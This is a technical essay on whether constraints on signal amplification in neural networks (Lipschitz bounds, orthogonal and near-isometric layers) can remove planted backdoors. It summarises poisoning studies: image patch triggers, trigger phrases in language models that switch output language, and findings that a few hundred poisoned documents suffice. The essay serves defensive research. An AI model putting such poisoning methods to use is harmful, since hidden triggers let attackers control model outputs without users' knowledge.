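# Do Limits on Signal Propagation Remove Rare Triggered Behaviors, and What Do They Cost?

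## Sensitivity, backdoors and the claim to be tested

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behavior, planted during training, that is set off by a chosen feature of the input called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works as its users expect, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor. Research on signal propagation concerns how strongly a network's layers amplify or shrink the signals that pass through them. One proposal for removing backdoors rests on the idea that if a tiny trigger can overturn a network's output, the network must amplify it strongly. Training that forbids strong amplification might then remove the backdoor while leaving the network's other abilities in place.

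### Layers and gains

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function and passes the new vector on. In an image classifier, the first vector holds the pixel values and the last holds a score for each possible label. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

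How much a layer can amplify depends largely on its matrix. Take this one:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (1.5, 1.5), which is 1.5 times as long, and (1, −1) into (0.5, −0.5), which is half as long. The factors 1.5 and 0.5, by which the matrix stretches or shrinks its principal input directions, are its singular values. Inputs in other directions are scaled by factors between these two. For example, (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5), which is about 12 percent longer. The largest singular value, here 1.5, is the matrix's spectral norm.

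The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), by comparison, rotates every vector without changing its length. Both its singular values are therefore 1, and the distance between any two inputs stays the same. A map that preserves distances is called an isometry.

The nonlinear function makes a layer's gain depend on the input at which it is measured. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at a given input, describes how the output responds to small changes there. Suppose a ReLU follows *W*. At (1, 1) both outputs are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the Jacobian is just *W*. At (1, −1) the second output is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the second row of the Jacobian becomes zero. The singular values are then about 1.12 and 0. A layer is near-isometric if all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1.

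A Jacobian covers the neighborhood of a single input. The Lipschitz constant covers every input at once. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write as

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{u\neq v}\frac{\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert}{\lVert u-v\rVert}$$

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 3, moving the input by 0.1 can never move the output by more than 0.3.

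### Why depth matters

Gains multiply along the chain. A small signal in the direction (1, 1) grows by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130, after passing through twelve copies of *W*, while one in the direction (1, −1) shrinks to 1/4,096 of its size. Twelve rotations leave the lengths of both signals unchanged. Small departures from a gain of 1 are fairly harmless at this depth. A gain of 1.05 per layer compounds to 1.8 over twelve layers and reaches 130 only after about a hundred.

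In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) noted that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth. To avoid this, they designed image classifiers that keep each hidden layer's constant at or below 1. They wanted to defend against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that an attacker computes against a finished network. The same remedy could also apply, at least in theory, to backdoors, which, unlike adversarial examples, someone has to plant in the network.

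The product of the norms is only an upper bound. For example, if *W* is followed by a matrix with rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), whose spectral norm is also 1.5, the product of the norms is 2.25. But the second matrix shrinks the direction that *W* stretches and stretches the one that *W* shrinks, so together they multiply every vector by 0.75. Real networks also have a gap between the bound and the true value. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, so engineers mostly work with upper bounds.

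Many modern networks also use residual layers, which output *x* + φ(*x*), where *x* is the layer's input and φ is the part with the learned weights. Luo and colleagues give the bound for such a layer as 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of φ. A constant of only 0.5 for φ therefore allows the gain of 1.5 in the example above.

### A patch and a phrase

A conditional behavior is an output pattern that appears only when the input has a particular feature. Networks have enormous numbers of them, nearly all learned from data that no one tampered with. A backdoor is a conditional behavior that someone planted, with a trigger they chose. This is usually done by poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data.

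In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor in an ordinary image network using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch, the trigger, on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. The poison fraction, which is the share of training examples with both the trigger and the planted label, was 10 percent by default. They then trained the network on the mixture of altered and unaltered images.

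Clean accuracy, the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, was about 94 percent. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears, was 100 percent for the simplest version of the attack. This rate excludes images that already belonged to the target class. The patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels.

This kind of attack goes back to *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify stop signs with a small yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. It misclassified about 90 percent of the marked stop signs this way, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for a detector trained without the backdoor. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent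 confidence. For handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to serve as the trigger.

In text, the trigger can be a phrase instead of a patch. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used three Latin-sounding words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", as the signal to switch from English to German. They inserted the phrase at a random point in ordinary documents and replaced the next 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a German translation. They then resumed training an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of these documents and clean ones.

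Clean accuracy is the share of texts without the trigger in which the model does not switch languages, and the attack success rate is the share of texts with the trigger in which it does. The success rate came close to 100 percent, and clean accuracy did not fall. Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. In some runs the model responded to these too, but further training on clean text soon stopped this, making the backdoor more precise.

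In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted similar triggers in a family of French-English models and released the models for others to study. One Latin phrase switches the output to French and another switches it to German. Each phrase appeared in 25,600 training samples, scattered among trillions of tokens, and training used each sample only once. The 8- and 24-billion-parameter models still switched language in 98 to 99 percent of the test documents that contained a trigger.

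Language models use attention, which lets a phrase affect text that comes long after it. An attention layer takes the vector the model holds for each token and computes three more from it: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. The scores are products of two functions of the input, so inputs ten times as large produce scores a hundred times as large. At that scale, a slight change in the input can shift nearly all the weight from one token to another, so standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. The bounds that Luo and colleagues collect apply within a limited region, and they grow with the length of the text and the size of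 the vectors.

### The claim in four premises

Zheng and colleagues spell out the intuition behind the proposal. A backdoor lets a small trigger flip the output, so it is natural to suspect a high Lipschitz constant. In a network that can amplify a faint signal 130 times, nine pixels may well be enough to settle the label. In a chain of isometries the trace of the patch is as faint at the end as it was at the start. One could therefore train every layer to be near-isometric, or go further and ask for dynamical isometry, the condition that all singular values of the whole network's input-output Jacobian are close to 1. Triggers would then lack the amplification they seem to need. (Zheng and colleagues themselves thought that a limit on the entire network might be too strict, and looked for the sensitive parts instead.)

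For the proposal to work, four things have to be true:

(a) Triggers need a steeper response than ordinary behavior does.

(b) The constraint really limits steepness from the network's input to its output.

(c) Training under the constraint gives up triggers first.

(d) Useful behaviors survive.

Premise (a) is less safe than the word "small" makes it look. The required slope is the output change a behavior needs divided by the input distance over which that change must happen. A patch that covers few pixels can still change those pixels a lot, so the input distance may not be small.

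Some backdoors also need no steep response. The construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts with a network that first multiplies its input by a random-looking matrix. The attacker, who supplied the matrix, knows a secret vector that it sends almost to zero. Adding this vector to any input gives a different input with nearly the same output, and under the paper's assumptions nobody without the secret can feasibly find such pairs. This attack differs from the patch or the phrase because the output hardly changes. A cap on amplification does not prevent it, and the proof even relies on the rest of the network having a bounded Lipschitz constant. Only the other half of near-isometry, the ban on shrinking, would exclude it, but any layer with fewer outputs than inputs must shrink some direction to zero.

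Detecting backdoors by the shape of a network's response to its input has a similar problem, because an effective attack need not leave a conspicuous mark there. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves this for kernel ridge regression, an exact mathematical model of very wide networks, by showing that a poisoning attack can stay effective while the curvature it leaves in the response vanishes. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes, so the result does not directly refute premise (a).

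Premise (b) is about engineering. The argument needs an end-to-end bound, which is a proven upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. A layer constraint, which limits the weights or the residual path of single layers, is easy to impose but does not guarantee a useful end-to-end bound. For example, if the learned branch of every residual layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, each layer may still have a gain of 2, and twelve layers together may have a gain of 4,096. If the network contains standard attention, it may have no overall bound unless the designer also limits the inputs or changes the attention mechanism.

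The rarity of triggered examples is doubtful support for premise (c). The argument is that training minimizes average loss, so a network with limited steepness should use it on the common cases. But in another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that makes models produce gibberish, and 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so cutting the fraction more than twentyfold did not protect the larger model. This weakens the argument from rarity, but none of these models trained under a sensitivity limit, so the experiment doesn't show what such a limit would do.

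The other doubt is that triggers may work through the same parts of the model as normal behavior. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads in the French-English models by how much they carried the effect of the Latin phrase, and again by how much they carried the language of ordinary text. The two rankings shared three to six of their top ten heads, depending on the model and the language. If the trigger acts through heads that already control the output language, it may need little extra steepness, and a constraint tight enough to disable it could also damage normal language choice. This backdoor was harmless, and they leave open whether harmful ones use existing circuits in the same way.

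Part of premise (c) also has theoretical support. Granziol showed that an input-gradient penalty, a training term that penalizes large derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, shrinks the patterns aligned with the poison. The penalty does this by reducing the network's capacity to fit data in general, so in that analysis the trade-off between safety and performance is unavoidable. This argument for (c) therefore bears directly on (d).

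Distinguishing rare behaviors from sharp ones helps in assessing premise (d). A behavior is rare if the feature that triggers it seldom occurs, and sharp if a small change in the input changes the output a lot. Backdoors in language models are often both. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes triggers as often being rare features of text, and the simplest are odd fragments such as "cf" or "bb". A behavior can also be sharp without being rare, since the word "not" is common and can reverse the right answer to a question. Stop signs half covered in snow are rare, but a classifier's response to them need not be sharp, because it can lose confidence gradually as the snow builds up. Some behavior that is both rare and sharp is necessary. Most text mentions neither hydroxyzine nor hydralazine, and their names are only a few letters apart, but they are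 different drugs for different conditions, so a model that fails to distinguish them is dangerous.

A user may legitimately want the same language switch that the Latin phrase produces, and can ask for it with an instruction just as short, such as "continue in German." In 2017, Gu and colleagues already expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers learned to defend against adversarial examples, because people use neural networks partly to recognize a particular property of an input and treat such inputs specially.

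## Signal-propagation theory and the ways to keep layers near-isometric

The requirement that no layer strongly amplify or shrink its signal is older than its use against backdoors. It comes from research into why very deep networks often failed to train. A major reason was their random initial weights. The theory describes networks at initialization, but training changes the weights, so anyone who wants to keep the property has to enforce it.

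### Order and chaos in random networks

In a wide network with random weights, a few averages are enough to predict what happens to a signal. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked this out for layers of *N* units in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They drew every weight from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/*N*, and every bias, the constant added to a unit's input, from one with variance σ_b². A unit's input *h* is then a sum of many small independent terms, so the inputs across a wide layer also follow a bell curve, and the theory needs only their variance *q*. Physicists call this kind of shortcut a mean-field approximation.

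The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. The *N* units of the previous layer each contribute σ_w²/*N* times the average of φ(*h*)², where φ is the nonlinear function, and the bias adds σ_b². This gives a rule for getting from one layer to the next:

$$q^{l}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2$$

Here *z* is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over *z*. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, *q* settles at a fixed value *q*\*, often within four layers, regardless of the size of the original input.

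Now take two inputs that differ by a tiny vector *u* at some layer. The next layer multiplies each component of *u* by the local slope φ′(*h*) and then applies the random weights. Each component of the result has a variance of σ_w²/*N* times the sum of φ′(*h*)²*u*², and there are *N* such components. On average, the squared length of the difference therefore grows by the factor

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big]$$

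Each layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference by an average factor χ, which is also the mean of the squared singular values of the layer's Jacobian. After *L* layers the factor is χ^*L*. For ReLU the slope is 1 for half of the units and 0 for the other half, so χ = σ_w²/2, and σ_w² = 2 gives exactly 1. Over fifty layers, a small difference grows to about 11 times its original length with σ_w² = 2.2 and shrinks to about 7 percent with σ_w² = 1.8.

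If χ is below 1, the activations for any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer until they are indistinguishable. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where the activations for nearly identical inputs drift apart. The boundary at χ = 1 is called the "edge of chaos".

At this stage the factor χ is the same for all small differences, whether or not they come from a trigger. In the ordered phase, the trace of a nine-pixel patch and the difference between a cat and a truck both fade. If a limit on gain removes triggers first, as premise (c) requires, that selectivity has to come from training.

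Training sends error signals backward through the same Jacobians, so the same factor determines whether they shrink or grow. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, tested this on images of handwritten digits in random networks of 240 layers with 300 units each. The gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight, vanished exponentially in the ordered phase and exploded in the chaotic phase.

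They also derived a depth scale, the number of layers over which information about the similarity of two inputs fades by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). This scale becomes infinite at the boundary. They tested networks of 10 to 300 layers and found that networks could be trained up to a depth of about six depth scales, but they could not explain this limit. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units, removes the boundary even when it switches off just 1 percent of them. At that rate, networks could be trained only up to about 100 layers.

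### Why a mean of 1 is not enough

At χ = 1, the mean squared singular value of the whole network's Jacobian is also 1, but individual singular values can be far from 1. For example, a ReLU layer reaches χ = 1 when its weight matrix is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, multiplied by √2. ReLU blocks about half of the units, so about half of the layer's singular values are √2, which amplifies those directions by 41 percent, and the rest are 0, which erases them. The mean of the squared values is still (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

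Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated what happens to the whole distribution as such layers pile up. The network's Jacobian is a product,

$$J=D^{L}W^{L}\cdots D^{2}W^{2}D^{1}W^{1}$$

where each *W* is a weight matrix and each *D* is a diagonal matrix of slopes. As in the two-matrix example of the first section, the result depends on how the directions line up. Free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with large random matrices, gets around this when the directions of the factors are unrelated. It encodes each distribution of squared singular values in a function called the S-transform, and the S-transform of the product is simply the product of the S-transforms:

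$$S_{JJ^T}=\left(S_{WW^T}\right)^{L}\left(S_{D^2}\right)^{L}$$

The calculation takes the S-transforms of the weights and the slopes, raises each to the power *L*, and converts the result back into a distribution. The predictions matched simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer.

For a function whose slope is always 0 or 1, the slopes enter only through *p*, the fraction of units with slope 1. With orthogonal weights at the boundary, the largest singular value of a deep network is approximately given by

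$$s_{\max}^2\approx\frac{1-p}{p}\,e\,L$$

For ReLU, *p* is one half whatever the weights are, so the square of the largest gain grows in proportion to depth. In a 200-layer network, the largest gain is about 23, or about 33 with Gaussian weights. The mean square gain stays at 1 because the gain in most other directions is close to zero. Changing σ_w does not change *p*, so plain ReLU networks cannot reach dynamical isometry.

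Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product over 200 layers allows a gain of about 10³⁰. The actual gain is 23 at typical inputs of a random network, but this does not limit the gain that training can produce.

S-shaped functions can avoid this problem. Pennington and colleagues used a simplified one, hard tanh, which has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. If the inputs to the units are small, nearly all of them fall on the sloped part, and *p* approaches 1. A *p* of about 1 − 1/*L* is enough. For 200 layers, that puts 99.5 percent of the units on the sloped part, and the largest gain drops to about 1.65. The weights must also be orthogonal, because a chain of Gaussian matrices spreads the singular values even with no nonlinear function between them.

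These networks are isometric because they are almost linear. Training has to push units out of the near-linear range of their activation function for the network to learn a nonlinear function, and that tends to spread the singular values again.

### Faster training, under some conditions

To test whether isometry matters in practice, Pennington and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers with 400 units each on CIFAR-10. All started at χ = 1, so only the spread of the singular values differed. They tried four training algorithms, searched for the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) each time, and averaged over 30 networks. The most isometric networks, which used tanh and orthogonal weights, learned several orders of magnitude faster than the least isometric, which used ReLU. For orthogonal tanh networks, training time grew only with the square root of the depth.

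Later work narrowed this result. Huang, Du and Xu (2020), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization*, proved that orthogonal and Gaussian starting weights give the same training dynamics in the limit of infinitely wide networks and small learning rates. They found the same in experiments with a five-layer tanh network and a nine-layer ReLU network. Orthogonal weights helped when the network was deep or the learning rate was large, provided the nonlinear function stayed close to linear.

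Exactly orthogonal starting weights have a clear advantage in extremely deep networks. In *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger*, Nowak, Gniecki and colleagues (2024) used them to train 1,000-layer networks with most of the weights removed and no residual connections or normalization. They also report, from earlier work, that ReLU networks can reach isometry if they have residual connections or share parameters between layers.

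All these experiments tested whether networks train and how fast. The proposal against backdoors uses the same central condition, but requires it to hold in the trained network.

### What training does to the spectrum

Pennington and colleagues also tracked isometry during training and found that it lasted for some time, then degraded. Networks that started slightly less isometric kept their isometry better than those that started closest to perfect isometry. They also learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy.

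Transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models, are not isometric even before training. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes two ways in which random attention can fail. In rank collapse, every token attends equally to all the others, and they end up with the same vector. Strong enough residual connections prevent this. In entropy collapse, attention concentrates on meaningless patterns.

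*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) calculates how gradient amplification grows with depth before training. In transformers with layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, amplification follows a power law, so doubling the depth multiplies it by a fixed factor. Replacing normalization with tanh-like functions makes amplification grow faster, as a stretched exponential.

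*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact layer Jacobians of three trained language models on 1,000 text samples. One measure is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 1 for an isometry. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was around a million in the first layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers, and between 100,000 and a million near the end.

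They also multiplied the layer Jacobians together and estimated how many directions the product still transmits with appreciable strength. For Llama, it was about seven of the 4,096 directions in the model's internal vectors. For OLMo 3 7B, they could compare the trained model with its untrained starting point, and the number fell from about 326 to about 42 during training. The untrained network was already far from isometric, and training moved it further away.

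Much of this collapse depends on structure that eigenvalues don't capture. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it doesn't change. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, yet it stretches (0, 1) about tenfold, to (10, 0.5). When Fernando and Guitchounts removed this kind of structure from Llama's Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the number of surviving directions rose from 7 to 45 and the overall gain fell by several orders of magnitude. A limit on eigenvalues would therefore leave much of the amplification unconstrained, so a useful constraint has to act on singular values.

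In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) found a similar pattern in the gains of individual components of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The largest singular value exceeded 1 at every layer, both for attention and for the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For attention, it grew roughly with the square root of the text's length. Yet a small disturbance to a token's starting vector grew quickly only in the first few layers, then leveled off in the middle layers and shrank before the output.

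Some of the strongest amplification in language models serves ordinary content. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, 2026) analyzed an interpretability method that averages a model's Jacobians over many texts and uses the average to translate the model's internal states into words. They showed that the method favors directions in which small changes grow across layers, last over many tokens and have the same effect in different contexts. They found such directions in all four open models they examined. A cap on gain would restrict these directions too. A trigger that works only in one rare context would barely affect the average.

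*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) also studies this drift theoretically. It models how the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant changes during training and derives that the bound grows without limit near convergence. If that holds for a given network, a good initialization matters less the longer the network trains.

### What each method does to the singular values

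Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value. Capping lowers only the singular values above a set limit, and orthogonalization replaces the matrix with the nearest one whose singular values are all 1.

| Method | Result for (3, 1, 0.2) | Strongest gain relative to weakest |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | (3, 1, 0.2) | 15 |
| Spectral normalization | (1, 0.33, 0.07) | 15 |
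| Capping at 1 | (1, 1, 0.2) | 5 |
| Full orthogonalization | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

All three methods bring the spectral norm down to 1, but only orthogonalization makes the matrix an isometry. Spectral normalization doesn't alter the relative strength of the signals. In a plain ReLU network without biases, dividing a weight matrix by 3 divides every class score by 3 and leaves their order unchanged. Applying spectral normalization to such a network after training would not change any of its decisions, including the backdoored ones. It can only make a difference during training, when larger gaps between the scores reduce the loss and the network has less gain to produce them.

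Ordinary normalization layers can cancel a limit on the weights, leaving the network as a whole unlimited. They rescale each vector to a standard size, so dividing the preceding weight matrix by 3 doesn't change their output. Their gain also varies with the input. Jaca and colleagues give the Jacobian of one common type, which removes any change along the vector's own direction and divides all other changes by the typical size of the vector's entries. If that size is 0.1, the layer amplifies those other changes tenfold.

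Capping changes the relative strengths of features. A trigger that relied on the direction with a gain of 3 would lose its advantage over a feature with a gain of 1, but so would any useful feature in that direction. Orthogonalization also raises the weakest gain fivefold. This strengthens a faint but useful signal in that direction, but it also amplifies any noise the network may have learned to suppress there and any trace of a trigger.

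Power iteration can find a matrix's largest singular value without decomposing the matrix. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, and repeats. The vector turns toward the direction with the largest gain. Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds for the attention Jacobian, which was too big to store.

Orthogonal matrices are harder to maintain, and the review by Luo and colleagues collects several methods. One, the Cayley transform, builds the weight matrix from another matrix *B* that training can change freely, as long as *B* is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −*B*):

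$$W=\left(I+\tfrac12 B\right)\left(I-\tfrac12 B\right)^{-1}$$

If *B* has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the result is the rotation from the first section, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). *W* remains exactly orthogonal however training changes *B*.

### The Parseval update

The Parseval networks of Cisse and colleagues use a cheaper and softer method. They start from a penalty on the distance between *WW*ᵀ and the identity matrix, which is zero when the rows of *W* are perpendicular and have length 1. Limiting the length of each row would not be enough, since two identical rows of length 1 have a spectral norm of √2. After every ordinary training step they take a single step that reduces the penalty:

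$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^TW$$

The number β sets the strength of the pull. The product *WW*ᵀ*W* has the same principal directions as *W*, with each singular value cubed, so the update acts on every singular value *s* separately:

$$s\leftarrow(1+\beta)s-\beta s^3$$

A value of 1 does not change. With β = 0.1, a value of 1.2 becomes 1.32 − 0.173 = 1.147, then 1.111, and continues toward 1. Close to 1, each step removes about a fifth of the remaining error. A value of 0.2 rises only to 0.219 in one step. A value of 3 drops past 1 to 0.6, then rises back toward 1 over later steps.

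A stronger pull can make the update diverge. With β = 0.5, the rule is identical to the simplest version of Björck orthogonalization, another method in the review by Luo and colleagues. It turns a starting value of 3 into −9, and the value then keeps growing in size, so the matrix has to be reasonably close to orthogonal before the update can help.

The update also competes with the main training objective. Suppose each training step raises a singular value by 0.01 because the network would benefit from more gain. With β = 0.1, the singular value settles about 4 percent above 1. The layer is therefore near-isometric, but its singular values are not guaranteed to stay below 1.

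Convolutional layers in image networks are harder to keep near-isometric because they apply the same small set of weights at every position. Each input value enters several overlapping windows, so a layer whose weight matrix has orthogonal rows can still amplify its input. Cisse and colleagues compensate by dividing the output by the square root of the window's width (for one-dimensional inputs). This keeps the gain at or below 1 but can leave it well below. Nowak and colleagues warn that penalties of the Parseval type do not guarantee that a convolution preserves lengths. They instead use a layer with an orthogonal matrix at the center of the window and zeros everywhere else, which preserves lengths exactly, but only at initialization.

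### Penalties on the Jacobian

All these methods act on weights. Another approach adds a term to the training loss that penalizes large entries in the network's Jacobian, usually the sum of their squares. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values. For singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2, it is 10.04, and the largest contributes 9. A small gradient step on this penalty shrinks all three in the same proportion, for example to 2.7, 0.9 and 0.18. The penalty therefore pushes every singular value toward zero, and only the main loss keeps them from getting there. To aim for isometry, the penalty has to be on each singular value's distance from 1.

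Such a penalty can measure the response of the whole network, including attention, normalization and how the layers line up, but only at the inputs where it is evaluated. A network can be flat around a clean image and around the same image with a patch, yet change steeply somewhere between the two, where there are no training examples. A limit on the singular values of the weights, by contrast, holds at every input. The input-gradient penalty, which has been tested with poisoned data, is a related method that uses the slope of the loss.

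### Residual connections

Even if the learned branch of a residual layer is a perfect isometry, the layer as a whole may not be. The layer adds the branch's output to its input, so its gain depends on the angle between them. The gain is 2 at 0 degrees, √2 at 90 degrees, and 0 at 180 degrees, where the two vectors cancel. A residual layer with orthogonal branch weights can therefore have any gain from 0 to 2.

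Cisse and colleagues avoid the doubling with a convex combination, a weighted average whose weights are positive and add up to 1:

$$\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\,\varphi(x),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

If the branch φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole layer. The network learns α, and after each training step the algorithm moves the weights back to the nearest valid combination.

This keeps signals from growing but not from shrinking. With α = 0.5 and a branch that rotates its input by 90 degrees, each layer has a gain of about 0.71, and 48 such layers shrink a signal to less than a ten-millionth of its original size. With α = 0.9, slightly under 1 percent of the signal survives. Near-isometry requires α close to 1, which means each layer changes its input very little.

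Shrinking the branch while leaving the input at full strength has the same effect. If each layer computes *x* + φ(*x*)/*L*, where *L* is the number of layers and φ again has a constant of at most 1, the whole stack has a Lipschitz constant below *e*, about 2.7, at any depth. *Transforming Rank* (2026) places such networks at one end of a trade-off. They pass signals on faithfully, but the gradients do less to make the layers build on one another's outputs.

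Researchers have also applied orthogonality to the residual path. For example, *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) mixes several parallel residual streams with orthogonal matrices.

### How close to 1 is close enough

If a layer's singular values all lie within a margin ε of 1, its strongest gain is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times its weakest. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses this ratio to bound how much such a map can distort distances locally. The ratio is about 1.105 for a margin of 5 percent, which looks harmless.

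Over 48 layers the margins compound:

$$0.95^{48}\approx0.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad1.05^{48}\approx10.4$$

One signal could thus grow tenfold while another lost more than 90 percent of its strength, a ratio of about 120 to 1. To keep the overall gain between one half and 2, every layer has to stay within about 1.4 percent of isometry. Gains that only approach 1 with depth do not guarantee such a bound, a point that *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) makes about random networks. If layer *l* has a gain of 1 − 1/*l*, for example, the gains from the second layer to the hundredth multiply to 1/100.

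These are worst cases, in which the same signal lies along the most or least favorable direction at every layer. If each layer's error were a random 5 percent up or down, the typical drift over 48 layers would be a factor of only 1.4. Fernando and Guitchounts found some support for the random case in language models, where the directions that one layer amplified most overlapped with those the next layer was most sensitive to about as often as chance would predict.

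The random case is unlikely to describe a trigger, however, because the attacker trains the network to respond to one specific signal, and training adjusts all the layers together to strengthen that response. If some path through the layers can amplify a signal tenfold, training on poisoned data can find it.

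## What a bound on sensitivity can rule out mathematically

Suppose engineers can build a network with an end-to-end sensitivity bound *L* that holds however much the network is trained on poisoned data. A short calculation then shows which triggers the bound excludes. The result depends mostly on how far a trigger moves the input, and many triggers move it quite far.

### From a bound to a required slope

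The scores that a classifier gives to the possible labels are its logits, and the label with the highest logit wins. The margin between two classes is the difference between their logits, *m*(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*). It equals the inner product of the logits with a vector that has 1 in position *i*, −1 in position *j* and 0 everywhere else. That vector has length √2. If the input moves by *d*, the logits move by at most *L*‖*d*‖, so

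$$|m(x+d)-m(x)|\le\sqrt2\,L\,\lVert d\rVert$$

The two sides are equal when the network spends its whole response on raising one logit and lowering the other by the same amount.

The inequality also implies that no change smaller than *m*/(√2*L*) can overturn a decision with margin *m*. This guarantee is called a certificate. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of networks built around it and stress that it shows a decision to be stable, not correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. A backdoored network can therefore have good certificates for its triggered images as well as its clean ones.

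A backdoor trigger that changes the input by *d* must turn a lead of *a* for the right class into a lead of *b* for the target class. This requires a slope of (*a* + *b*)/‖*d*‖, which is possible only if √2*L* is at least that large, where *L* is the bound on the network's sensitivity. A bound can therefore remove the trigger and spare every behavior worth keeping only if the trigger requires a steeper slope than any of those behaviors.

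Comparing behaviors requires holding *a* and *b* fixed. Networks usually convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), where *m* is the margin. A confidence of 99 percent requires a margin of 4.6. Switching from 99 percent confidence in one class to 99 percent in the other changes the margin by 9.2, so *L* must be at least 6.5/‖*d*‖.

### How far a patch moves an image

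A 3-by-3 patch on a color image covers 27 numbers, one for each pixel and color. If the patch changes each by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, it moves the image a distance of 0.5 × √27, or about 2.6. Researchers often report certificates at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, treat as a community standard. The patch moves the image about 18 times that far, so a certificate at that radius does not cover it. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales networks with bounded sensitivity up to billions of parameters, also reports results at 72/255 and 108/255. The patch moves the image about six times the larger of these distances.

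Distance in this sense has little to do with how visible a change is. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a small CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 is hard to see, but it adds up to a distance of 1.7.

Distances between ordinary images are a better comparison. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) reports how far each CIFAR-10 image lies from the nearest image of a different class. For 95 percent of the images, the distance is at least 4.58. The faint patch therefore needs at least 1.8 times the slope that separates those images, which partly supports premise (a). But a patch that turns all 27 values from 0 to 1 moves the image by 5.2, so it can need less slope than separating ordinary images of different classes, such as a cat and a dog.

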